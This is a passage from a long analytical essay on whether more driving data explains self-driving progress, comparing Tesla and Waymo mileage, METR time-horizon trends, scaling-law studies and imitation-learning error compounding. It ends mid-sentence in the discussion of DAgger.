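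Remote staff cannot prevent a crash that is about to happen. A person may need two seconds to make sense of an unfamiliar picture and react, and a car doing 15 metres a second travels 30 metres in that time. The mobile connection adds further delay. The software therefore has to deal with anything that develops that fast. It also has to detect when it is stuck and stop somewhere safe.

Remote staff are left to handle slow, confusing situations, and many of the situations that fleets rarely record are of that kind. Waymo's cars in California stop for advice about once every 206 miles. If every one of those stops were a crash, there would be no service, but most only make the passenger wait. A company with remote staff can open before its software can handle everything, and then learn from the requests.

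The arrangement has weaknesses. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city, and so many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at once that some blocked junctions while they waited. A car out of mobile coverage cannot send a request. Musk told investors in July that Tesla would therefore put satellite links in the Cybercab, its two-seat taxi without a steering wheel.

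Dow writes that Tesla first moved its safety staff from the front seat to a car following behind, and now allows occasional remote control, in which a person at a distance drives the car rather than just giving advice. "Driverless" therefore describes only who is in the car, and two companies' driverless miles may involve different amounts of human help.

### The ten-billion-mile threshold

The comparison between Tesla and Waymo is the closest thing the field has to a natural experiment. Tesla has had far more driving to record, while Waymo has had more sensors, maps and years of work on driverless operation.

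In January 2026, Musk said unsupervised driving would require ten billion miles of data. Tesla's total passed that mark by 4 May, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026), which also reports that the fleet's daily mileage had risen from 14 million miles at the start of the year to about 29 million. If that pace has held, the total is now around 16 billion miles.

In Tesla's 2016 master plan, Musk expected worldwide regulatory approval to require about six billion miles. Tesla reached six billion in October 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), and the new figure followed about three months later. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since the first was for approval and the second for training, but neither came with a derivation.

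By July, eleven weeks after its fleet passed ten billion supervised miles, Tesla had driven 380,000 driverless miles, or one for every 25,000-plus supervised miles. Waymo had reached 270 million driverless miles by the end of June with a few thousand cars, while Tesla had delivered 9.7 million cars and had 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions.

Tesla's reported mileage has grown quickly since. The company announced its millionth driverless mile on 3 September. By the end of that month the total was just under two million, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. On 2 December it announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes that Tesla did not make clear whether this total includes supervised rides, whereas 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026) describes all of it as driverless.

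Some arithmetic suggests that the total counts only driverless miles. *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里* (常岩CY, 2026) reports that the fleet now averages about 230,000 miles a day, up from about 80,600 in mid-October. Steady growth between those two rates would add roughly 6.5 million miles, and early October perhaps another million. With September's two million, the sum is between nine and ten million. A total that included supervised rides should be higher, because paying customers had already travelled 2.5 million miles by July, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. The calculation fails if Tesla's daily counter also includes supervised miles.

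Tesla's robotaxis now cover about 1.6 million miles a week. Waymo was driving more than 4 million a week in March, and at that rate its total would be about 360 million today. Waymo is still far ahead in total miles, but its lead in weekly miles is much smaller than it was in the summer.

These figures are strong evidence against the simplest form of the data view. Waymo started carrying members of the public without a driver after about a five-hundredth of the ten billion miles that Musk later called necessary, so that mileage cannot be a general requirement. Tesla also made no visible jump when it crossed the threshold. Its first driverless rides in Austin came months before that point, and in July Musk was still telling investors that the "march of nines", the slow progress from 99% reliability to 99.9% and beyond, was the only real limit on the robotaxi service.

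Driverless miles grew about 26-fold in the nineteen weeks after that call, which a defender of the data view could cite as roughly what one would expect if the fleet had just become large enough. The timing fits, but in the same months Tesla was also changing its software, putting more cars on the road and starting to use the Cybercab. Elluswamy said in July that the next software version, V15, had about seven major lines of improvement, and that the robotaxis were already running an early build with 40% of that work merged in. Nobody outside the company can separate the effect of reaching ten billion miles from the effect of V15.

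### Why the comparison is not clean

Waymo also uses lidar and detailed maps, which may make it easier to launch a driverless service in one city but more expensive to expand to a hundred. Tesla set itself a harder problem by doing without them, so its greater need for data may come from that choice rather than from driving itself. If so, Musk's threshold applies to cars that rely on cameras and have no detailed maps, and Waymo's success at 20 million miles doesn't contradict it.

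Computing power inside the car is another constraint. Waymo can put an expensive computer in each of a few thousand taxis, but Tesla's software has to run on whatever computer the company built into customers' cars, sometimes years ago. Tesla planned a reduced "Lite" version of the software for older models. Musk told investors in July that upgrading every camera-equipped car with a computer older than the fourth generation would make financial sense at some point. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October the company passed over a leading shareholder question on the subject. Many of Tesla's cars can therefore record driving data to train a network that their own computers cannot run.

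Miles also differ in where they are driven. Tesla's supervised miles come from almost every kind of road, but in July its driverless service operated in only six cities in Texas and Florida, and often only in their outlying areas. Kothari mentions that both states put fewer restrictions on driverless cars than most. A driverless mile in a quiet suburb is a weaker test than one in central San Francisco, and a company can raise its total by choosing easier streets.

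The number of cars on the road also reflects how much risk a company accepts. Musk argued in July that a single injury would make headlines worldwide and lead regulators to clamp down, so Tesla was expanding only as fast as it could without hurting anyone. If he was right, the small number of cars in July understated what the software could do. The later growth could equally mean that Tesla began accepting more risk, which only crash records can show.

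The most serious problem is that only a small fraction of the miles driven are used in training. At an average of 30 miles an hour, ten billion miles is more than 300 million hours of driving. Even a training set a hundred times larger than Tesla's 2021 collection would hold less than a thousandth of those hours. How much a company gets out of that driving depends on its methods, namely its triggers, its labelling and the work of its engineers.

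Tesla's plans for the Cybercab show that recorded miles do not carry over completely from one car to the next. Tesla already had billions of miles from its other cars, but Musk explained in July that the company first had to drive Cybercabs fitted with steering wheels and pedals to collect data specific to the new chassis. The same V15 network was to run in all the models, so the new data was for calibration rather than for learning to drive again.

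### Tesla's reply

Tesla argues that Waymo's lead matters less than how easily each company can expand. Waymo has to equip costly cars and map each new city, while Tesla says a network that has learned to drive from millions of cars in many places should work in a new city with little preparation. Elluswamy expects the time needed to launch in a city to fall towards zero, until Tesla opens whole states at once. When an analyst asked in July why the company kept adding cities with only dozens of cars instead of building a large fleet in one, Elluswamy replied that the aim was to prove that the software could work in many places. Other executives added that a small fleet let them fix operational problems, and that each city had its own rules to satisfy.

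The growth since then supports part of this. Tesla reached 10 million miles less than a year after its first driverless rides, whereas Waymo took a decade to cover the same distance. A crowd-sourced tracker that Kothari cites now lists more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis. But Tesla started with better chips, transformers and Waymo's proof that a driverless service was possible, none of which Waymo had in 2009. Waymo has also expanded, and served 15 American cities by October.

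Wayve's experience suggests that Tesla may be right about how quickly a system can expand to new cities, but that owning a fleet has little to do with it. Kendall reports that Wayve has also moved quickly into new cities without detailed maps, using varied recordings from other companies' vehicles. If both companies are right, varied data and an end-to-end design make a system easy to move to new places, and a fleet of millions is one way to collect such data.

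Musk told shareholders on 3 December that he was 99% confident unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year", as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*. At the same meeting he was more cautious about letting private owners recover stuck cars remotely, which he called dangerous functionality to give to everyone on the internet. Cybercabs still run only inside fixed areas. To drive unsupervised everywhere, a privately owned Tesla would need some other way to recover when the software gets stuck. The obvious solution is for the owner to take over, but that isn't possible in a car without a steering wheel.

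## The view that self-driving is a warning about slow progress

Musk has marketed the prospect of a self-driving car to Tesla owners since 2016, but the expected date has repeatedly slipped. In October 2026, six weeks before Musk gave shareholders his 99% forecast, Elluswamy predicted that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that he described this as owners adding their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet, so the cars would drive unsupervised only where that service already runs.

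Delays like this have led some people to draw a different lesson from self-driving. They agree that it is a model for other fields, but they think it shows how long it takes to get from an impressive demonstration to a product people can depend on.

### Demonstrations and products

Karpathy made the fullest case for this lesson in October 2025, in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He pointed out that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo took him around Palo Alto in a car that drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix six years later. Karpathy said self-driving was still nowhere near done, because to him it means that people don't have to get a driving licence.

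A perfect ride is weak evidence that self-driving software is reliable. Software that fails on one trip in ten still has about a 35% chance of giving ten perfect rides in a row, and a passenger would find it hard to distinguish from software that fails once in 100,000 trips. Karpathy said he is now extremely unimpressed by demonstrations of any kind, especially those prepared in advance. He rates a demonstration a little higher if he can interact with it, but even then the developers have not yet dealt with all the situations that a product meets in ordinary use.

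He thinks the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failures have serious consequences. People will still use a program that suggests film titles if it is wrong one time in ten, but a car that is wrong that often can't be more than a demonstration.

### The march of nines

The work in between is the "march of nines" that Musk also mentioned to investors. Karpathy counts 90% reliability as the first nine and 99% as the second, and he claims that every nine takes the same amount of work. The table shows what this means for trips in a driverless car.

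| Trips without a failure | Failures per 100,000 trips | Failures removed by this nine | Time between failures for someone who takes ten trips a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 90,000 | 1 week |
| 99% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10 weeks |
| 99.9% | 100 | 900 | 2 years |
| 99.99% | 10 | 90 | 19 years |
| 99.999% | 1 | 9 | 190 years |

Each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, so a team with a 90% demonstration has done a fifth of the work needed to reach 99.999%. The fifth nine prevents nine failures per 100,000 rides, compared with 90,000 for the first, and few passengers would notice the improvement. The operator would, because at half a million rides a week, roughly Waymo's volume, it reduces failures from 50 a week to five.

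With steady effort, the failure rate falls exponentially. If a team gains r nines a year, the failure rate after t years is

f(t) = f(0) × 10^(−rt)

Suppose each nine takes two years, so r is 0.5. The failure rate then falls by about 68% a year, or by half every seven months. Even at that quick pace, getting from 90% to 99.999% takes eight years, because the failure rate has to fall by a factor of 10,000. So a field can take a very long time to produce a usable product even if its progress never slows.

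Karpathy's experience fits that example. He thought Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months, though he said he didn't know the exact number. He gave the rule from memory, without measurements or a definition of failure.

The rule that each nine takes equal work may be optimistic, because engineers need examples of failures to fix, and failures become rarer as reliability improves. Collecting 100 failures takes 100,000 trips if one trip in 1,000 fails, but ten million if one in 100,000 does. A fleet would have to grow tenfold with every nine to supply examples at the same pace, unless engineers could get them from simulation. However, the rule is about work rather than years. A field that doubled its spending every year would get through its later nines faster than its earlier ones, so it wouldn't necessarily follow self-driving's timeline.

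### Which fields share the problem

Karpathy argued that mistakes in serious software, like mistakes in driving, can do great harm. An error in production code can open a security hole and leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. Patel estimated that human drivers make about one mistake every 400,000 miles, or seven years. A coding agent with the same error rate per unit of work would make a mistake in much less than seven years, because it produces code far faster than a person. Karpathy exempted casual programming, where someone whose program breaks loses only the time it takes to try again.

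One of Patel's objections to the comparison was that developers of self-driving cars spent much of the decade on basic perception and common sense, which today's large models already have. If so, putting AI to work in a new profession would be more like taking an existing driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not sure how much of this language models already provide, since they still have many gaps. He agreed that they are more general than driving software, and thought that building for a single purpose might even be harder.

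Patel also pointed out that a car has to react at once, which limits the size of its model. He added that serving another customer means building another car, whereas another copy of a language model costs little. Karpathy thought the point about reaction time was roughly right. He conceded the point about the cost of copies almost entirely, saying that bits are "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

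This concession narrows the warning a good deal. The argument is then strongest for robots, which fleet enthusiasts most want to build, and weaker for AI that works on a computer.

Some of the delay in self-driving had little to do with data or reliability. Karpathy mentioned law, insurance and public attitudes. People have put traffic cones on Waymo's cars, and he asked what the equivalent would be in other fields. He also said that Waymo's service was not yet economical and had more people involved remotely than passengers might expect, though he admitted he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

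### From slow cars to slow AI

Some sceptics went further than Karpathy in late 2025. They argued that self-driving should already be solved if the world were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any economically valuable task as well as a person. In their view, Tesla had had an ideal chance to show that enough data and training would produce a car that drives anywhere, but it had not produced one.

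The sceptics also cited the companies that had given up. General Motors ended its Cruise robotaxi business in December 2024, and Uber, Lyft and Apple had already dropped their projects. In 2018 Waymo made deals for up to 82,000 cars from Jaguar and Chrysler, but in August 2025 it had only about 2,000 in service. The sceptics asked why there were so few if the technology worked.

Defenders of shorter timelines replied that Tesla's record was not a fair test. The computer in its current cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the network however much data Tesla trains it on, while models that run in data centres have no such limit. The sceptics answered that Tesla could fit a few test cars with computers costing $100,000, and would have good reason to show the result publicly if it worked. The defenders thought it made little sense to train a special model for cars that Tesla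 could never sell in quantity.

The two sides also disagreed widely about how much Tesla's software had to improve. One estimate was 5 to 20 times. The other was more than 10,000 times, because it counted every time a driver took over and compared that rate with a target of one per million miles.

Coding was the sceptics' other example of a missed date. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast that AI would write 90% of code by the end of the year. The sceptics thought this had essentially no chance of happening even in 2026, while people who used the latest coding agents replied that Amodei was only slightly early.

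Some of these premises have held up much better than others in 2026. The one about coding has done worst, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, though that is a narrower claim than AI writing 90% of all commercial code. In February, a researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that software forecasts made just a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

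The claim that Tesla's approach had failed is also out of date, because Tesla now runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. The claim that no company has a car that can drive anywhere still holds. According to Lambert, Tesla's service in October still kept to low-speed routes and largely avoided highways.

*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo's fleet had doubled to roughly 4,000 cars by October. Sceptics had expected about that much growth, since Waymo had already said it would add some 2,000 cars in 2026. Reaching 20,000 by the end of 2027 would be much faster growth than before, but the plan comes from unnamed people familiar with it, and the industry's history is a good reason to wait until the cars are on the road before treating it as progress.

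Regardless of these numbers, one weakness of the inference from cars to general AI is that it assumes a machine would learn to drive before it learned to do most professional work. But AI agents already complete day-long programming tasks, while Tesla's taxis still keep to their zones. A delay in driving is therefore weak evidence of when an AI will be able to do a job that involves no driving.

Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to take about a decade, partly because of his years in self-driving, and expects economic growth to stay near its usual 2% a year throughout. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks a decade is possible but "still not that much time". He thinks slow, continuous progress ends in the same place as fast progress. In his view, the extra years give people time to prepare, which they may or may not use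 well, but are no reason to expect that life will stay normal or that humans will keep control.

Mowshowitz thinks self-driving is growing exponentially but has not yet reached most people. Waymo gave 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025, and he cited forecasts of about 500,000 by the end of 2025 and perhaps 1.5 million by the end of 2026. He roughly estimates that Americans take 100 million taxi and ride-hailing trips a week.

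Growth has been slower than those forecasts. In October Stumpf still put Waymo at more than half a million rides a week, the level it had reached in the spring. California had a record September, with about 357,000 rides a week, but only after what Hubbard calls a sluggish summer. The past year's evidence on the speed of adoption favors the delay view. Mowshowitz's main point is about what happens when a delay ends, and ride counts aren't evidence for or against that.

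### Driving and software on one scale

So far the evidence on pace has been anecdotes and missed dates, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, provides numbers. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, mainly in terms of their time horizon. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes 50% of the time.

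For most fields METR used existing tests. It assumed that the odds of success fall as tasks get longer, according to

log-odds of success = β × log₂(h / t)

where t is the time a person needs and h is the AI's time horizon. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%. The slope β measures how strongly length predicts failure, and averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks.

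Driving has no list of tasks, so METR used a different method for Tesla's Full Self-Driving. A disengagement is when the system stops driving and the person takes over, and METR treated an hour of driving without one as success at an hour-long task. The data came from FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with reports from two apps. METR dropped software versions with few miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

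A hypothetical version that goes 100 miles between disengagements would drive for 150 minutes between them on average, with fifty city miles taking 100 minutes and fifty highway miles taking 50. If disengagements are equally likely at every moment, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/150). That chance falls to one half at 150 × ln 2, so the time horizon is about 104 minutes.

Measured this way, Tesla's time horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software and reasoning, but their horizons grew at a similar rate, so a field can start far behind and still improve quickly. METR found no field, including driving, in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

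If the distance between failures doubles at a steady rate, each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of time, as in the march of nines. Each nine means ten times fewer failures, so the distance between them must double 3.3 times. At Tesla's measured pace, that takes about five and a half years. This is two to three times as long as Karpathy recalls, but he was describing earlier years and probably using a different definition of failure.

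METR has not published a newer figure for driving, but its software figures have moved further ahead. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time since 2023 of about 131 days, compared with 165 on the old set. By May, the tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

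### Why the pace differs

Some of the gap may come from how performance was measured. METR warns that owners may switch the system on only where they know it works, which would make its measured performance too high. Owners who come to trust the software may also use it on harder roads, which would hide some of the improvement over time. METR considers the choice of Tesla the bigger problem, since Waymo was probably far ahead but doesn't publish the necessary data.

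Disengagements are also a poor guide to when a company can remove the driver. The imaginary version with 100 miles between disengagements falls short of Patel's human standard of 400,000 miles between mistakes by a factor of 4,000, or 12 doublings, which would take 20 years at Tesla's pace. Yet Tesla gave its first public rides without a safety monitor about half a year after METR's post. It could do this because it chose easy areas and had remote staff, and because many disengagements prevent nothing worse than a missed exit. Waymo's cars would also look mediocre by this measure. If every stop for remote assistance in California counted as a failure, they would fail once per 206 miles, which at city speed gives a time horizon of under five hours.

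The other trends are biased in the opposite direction. They come from tests, which METR expects to be easier than real work, and researchers tend to build tests for things that AI is about to learn. Driving was the only field in the comparison with data from everyday use. Part of the difference between 20 months and four may come from measuring driving on roads and the other fields with tests.

Driving's high reliability standard, the usual explanation for its slow progress, can't directly account for METR's result, because METR applied the same 50% standard to every field. A stricter standard delays the product without changing how fast the time horizon grows. The high standard could matter indirectly if Tesla's engineers spend their time on rare, dangerous failures that hardly affect the average distance between disengagements.

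The reliability standard matters more for interpreting the fast trends. With a slope of 0.6, an agent with a two-hour time horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds, assuming the curve holds at that level, which nobody has checked. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones. It expects that horizon to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons do. Software agents also face a march of nines, but on those assumptions each further nine on a given task takes close to four doublings, or about 15 months at one doubling every four months, which is several times faster than Tesla's measured rate.

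Users of software can also tolerate failures that passengers can't. METR gives the example of an agent based on GPT-5 with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeds on a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Users who learn which tasks it does reliably can delegate those and check its work on the others, but if a car gets one junction in a thousand wrong, its passenger can't reject the result.

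Driving itself may also explain the slow progress. Software test tasks are cheap to run and score, so a model can attempt them over and over and learn from its failures. A car that learned this way on public roads would injure people, so companies have to do it in simulation. Developers of language models could also keep making their networks bigger, while a self-driving network is limited by the computer in the car. Spending on language models has been enormous, and METR did not adjust any of its trends for money or computing power.

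Agents that operate a computer screen have to interpret images and act on them, as a car does, yet they improved about as fast as models that only handle text. That suggests that acting in the physical world slows progress more than interpreting images does. But METR's evidence for slow progress in the physical world comes only from Tesla's cars, which have fixed computers and no lidar. Finding out how much of the delay is specific to Tesla would require Waymo's figures.

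## How far more recorded driving improves a driving model

If a shortage of recordings held self-driving back, a driving model should get much better when engineers train it on more of them. In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA, Waymo and Cruise each published a test of this, in which they trained one kind of network on growing amounts of human driving. More recordings improved the model in all three studies, but how much depended heavily on the size of the network and on whether the researchers scored its predictions or its driving.

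### Reading a scaling law

Researchers usually sum up such experiments in a scaling law, a formula for how error falls as the training data grows:

error = a·D^(−b) + c

Here D is the amount of data, and a, b and c come from fitting the formula to the results. The larger b is, the faster the error falls. The last term, c, is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

Suppose b is 0.25, a value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and a model trained on 1,000 hours of driving is off by 1 metre on average. Of that error, 0.4 metres is the floor, which more data can't lower unless the model changes, and the other 0.6 metres shrinks with more data. Halving that part takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is 2⁴, or 16 times. So 16,000 hours bring the total error down to 0.7 metres, and 256,000 hours bring it to 0.55. To halve the total error, the shrinking part has to fall from 0.6 metres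 to 0.1, a factor of six, which takes 6⁴, or about 1,300, times the original data.

Halving the part of the error above the floor takes about six times as much data if the exponent b is 0.4, and about a thousand times as much if b is 0.1.

### How fast the error falls

Naumann and colleagues trained NVIDIA's simple end-to-end network on ten collections of driving, each twice the size of the last, from 16 hours to 8,192. They measured the distance between the car's predicted position three seconds ahead and its actual position. With one camera and the smaller of two networks, the last doubling, from 4,096 hours to 8,192, reduced the error from 0.94 metres to 0.91, or about 3%.

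The fitted exponent was about 0.4, which is fairly steep, but by then the network's error had almost reached its floor of roughly 0.85 metres. The team estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000. These figures may be too low, because the formula, when fitted to collections of up to 2,048 hours, predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

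However, the floor was a limit of the network, not of driving itself. A larger network, with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million, matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours of recordings, more than 5,000 fewer than the smaller one needed.

| Manoeuvre | Smaller network, 4,096 hours | Smaller network, 8,192 hours | Hours the larger network needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
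| Keeping lane | 0.90 m | 0.88 m | 2,970 |
| Changing lane | 1.58 m | 1.54 m | 1,815 |
| Turning | 1.79 m | 1.73 m | 2,597 |

Errors in turns were about twice as large as in lane keeping, and turns also improved the most with the last doubling of the data. Turns make up only about 5% of the recordings, which probably explains both results. In a test on 512 hours of recordings, adding side cameras reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4–5% but had no effect on lane keeping.

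Cruise's experiment covered a far wider range of network sizes and gives the data view its best support. In *DriveGPT*, Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 1.5 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 120 million segments of human driving from the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. The networks received a map and the positions of nearby road users instead of camera images, and predicted movement step by step, like Waymo's MotionLM. The team scored each network on 10 million examples kept out of training, using a loss that is higher when the network gives less probability to what the driver did.

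That loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of only 0.102, so halving it would take about 900 times as much data. Huang and colleagues estimated that they would need 350 million more segments to lower it by another 10%, and 1.4 billion more to lower it by 20%.

The loss is a poor measure of how much the extra data improved the model, though. The next table shows results for a network of 26 million parameters, scaled so that its score on the smallest dataset is 100.

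| Training segments | Average distance from the driver's path | Planned paths that left the road | Planned paths that hit another road user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 21 million | 56 | 33 | 27 |
| 85 million | 50 | 24 | 22 |
| 120 million | 49 | 20 | 20 |

Collisions fell by 80% between the smallest and largest datasets, while the loss fell by about a third according to the fitted formula. Because the loss is an average, a small change in it can include a large change in the mistakes that matter. Most of the benefit came from the first tenfold increase in data, which removed nearly three-quarters of the collisions. The next increase, of almost sixfold, removed about a quarter of those left.

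Cruise's team also tested whether larger networks could make up for a lack of data. With 21 million segments or fewer, extra size barely helped. With 42 million segments, it helped up to 12 million parameters, and with 120 million segments, up to about 94 million parameters. Beyond that, the loss levelled off and then got worse. The team concluded that data "remains the bottleneck".

Two other results from the same work complicate that conclusion. The team compared its step-by-step design with an older one that produces the whole path at once. The older design was better in small networks, but the new one overtook it at about 8 million parameters and kept improving, so a change of method made the same recordings more useful. The researchers also trained a network on Cruise's 120 million segments and then tuned it on Waymo's much smaller public dataset. This network beat one trained on the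 public dataset alone by at most 3%. The two datasets differ in sensor noise and in how people drive, so recordings from one company's fleet may be much less useful to another.

### What has to grow along with the data

Waymo's study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), used the most driving of the three, with nearly 60 million 30-second clips, or about 500,000 hours. Safety drivers had driven all of it by hand, over 5.6 million miles, which is about 2% of the driverless mileage Waymo had reported by mid-2026. The networks used five seconds of data on road users' positions, lane lines and traffic lights to predict the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds.

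The researchers trained 84 networks of between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, at seven levels of total computation. For a fixed amount of computation there is a trade-off. A small network can get through many examples but can't learn much from each, while a large one runs out of computation after a few. The best result is somewhere in between, and it moves as the budget C grows:

best network size ∝ C^0.63, best number of examples ∝ C^0.44

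With ten times the computation, the best network is 4.3 times larger and trains on 2.8 times as many examples. A company that doubles its recordings should therefore make the network about 2.7 times larger and use nearly five times as much computation to train it. Waymo's team summarizes this by saying the model should grow 1.5 times as fast as the dataset.

That is hard to reconcile with the claim that only data was lacking. A company that collected twice as much driving but kept the same network and training computers would waste some of the data. The problem is worse for a company whose network has to run on a computer it installed in customers' cars years ago. More computation in the car can also partly replace a larger network. Waymo's team had small networks generate up to 1,024 possible futures and group the similar ones. This made the small networks competitive with larger ones, until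 extra samples stopped helping.

But the ratio only describes how to use a growing budget when recordings are plentiful, as they were at Waymo. It can't show which input a company lacked in 2015. Another of Waymo's results favours the data view. For the same amount of computation, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed many more examples relative to its size. The researchers suspect this is because most driving is uneventful, so a network needs a lot of it to encounter the less common kinds. They suggest collecting more data or sampling it better.

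Waymo's curve also began to level off. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether they were approaching a real limit on how predictable people are. They thought it more likely that their dataset was too small, that their training examples overlapped, or that a list of positions leaves out too much about the scene. Positions alone don't show which way a pedestrian is looking, for example, and a driver can learn a good deal from that.

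### Which miles are worth recording

A car that records its own driving also records the road users around it. To measure how useful this extra data is, Waymo's researchers trained some networks only on the movements of other road users and then tested them on the Waymo car. The networks did reasonably well and improved with scale at a similar rate. Ten miles of observing others were about as useful as two or three miles of data that included a safety driver's own driving.

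This matters for driverless fleets because their cars still record people driving nearby, and a model can learn from those examples. If the ratio holds outside this experiment, the recordings from Waymo's driverless miles contain a lot of usable human driving. The ratio is uncertain because Waymo's own cars recorded all the data, so even the "observed" drivers were always near a Waymo and on roads where Waymo drives.

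The choice of recordings can matter more than the quantity. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on 30,000 hours of driving in which adding rare scenarios improved a model more than adding random ones. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses scaling laws to choose recordings. The method divides a dataset into groups and estimates how quickly more of each group would improve each part of a driving score. It then repeatedly adds recordings from the group with the largest expected gain. It outperformed other selection methods while using up to 80% less data. A scaling law measured on randomly selected recordings may therefore understate how much a well-chosen hour can improve a model. Tesla's data engine is based on the same reasoning.

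### Better predictions and better driving

Nearly all these gains were measured in open-loop tests, in which the network's steering doesn't control the car. When Naumann and colleagues tested their networks in a simulator, the gains soon stopped. They used two motorway scenes with little traffic, where the car mostly had to stay in its lane, and measured how far it got before leaving the road. The distance rose until the training set reached 256 hours and then stayed at around a kilometre. Larger planning layers didn't help, and neither did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's.

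In a more encouraging result from Waymo, failures in simulation fell steadily as training computation grew, in step with the improvement in open-loop results. The researchers gave their networks a route to follow and ran them in 30-second scenes, where other road users either repeated their recorded movements or reacted to the car. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The researchers warn that they tested too narrow a range to establish a law. Data, network size and computation all grew together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of data.

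The NVIDIA and Waymo set-ups differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. NVIDIA's network worked from camera images of a single instant, while Waymo's had accurate positions and five seconds of history. Waymo's simulated car also generated 128 candidate plans ten times a second, each time choosing one close to the consensus.

Only Cruise reported driving a real car. The network that drove it had 8 million parameters and produced a plan in under 50 milliseconds. Cruise's largest network was 175 times bigger. Cruise gave examples, such as a drive around two double-parked vehicles in dense traffic, but no failure rate. The examples show that a network trained this way can drive, but not how much the 120 million segments contributed.

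### How small errors compound

A well-known explanation for NVIDIA's result is that copying a driver differs from most machine learning, because each action changes what the model has to deal with next. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed how severe the resulting errors can be in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010).

A drive has T steps, and its error score is the number of steps on which the model drives badly. In the kinds of situations human drivers get into, the model picks a wrong action with probability ε.

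1. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε.
2. The mistake puts the car somewhere that human drivers seldom go, for example half a metre too close to the kerb and pointing at it. The recordings have almost no examples from there. In the worst case, the model drives badly for the rest of the trip.
3. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T, a first mistake at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on down to 1 for the last step.
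4. The expected cost is therefore at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which equals ε × T(T + 1)/2.

The model's total error can grow with the square of the length of the drive. The published bound, which is slightly looser, adds T²ε to the human driver's own total error, where T is the number of time steps in the drive and ε is the rate at which the model departs from the human's choices in situations the human encountered.

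Suppose the model makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 100,000 wrong. In a one-minute drive it makes 600 decisions, and the formula gives an average of 1.8 bad steps. Doubling the drive to two minutes quadruples the average to 7.2. If the model always recovered straight away, the averages would be 0.006 and 0.012.

More recordings reduce ε, but the expected cost still grows with the square of the drive's length. To make a drive ten times longer at the same expected cost, engineers have to reduce ε by a factor of 100. With the exponent of 0.25 from the earlier example and no floor on the error, that takes 100 million times as much data. If errors did not compound, ε would have to fall only by a factor of ten, which takes 10,000 times as much data. Ordinary footage is also poorly suited to reducing these errors, because careful drivers rarely get into the positions from which the model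 has to recover.

### Corrections from where the model goes wrong

The remedy is to record the right action in the situations the model itself gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, called their version DAgger, for dataset aggregation. First, a model trains on an expert's driving. Then the model drives, and the expert gives the action they would have taken in each situation it reached. These actions are added to the dataset, the model trains again on all of it, and the cycle repeats. If the model drifts towards the kerb, the next version trains on examples of steering away from it.

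Because ε now measures mistakes in situations that the model really meets, the bound becomes

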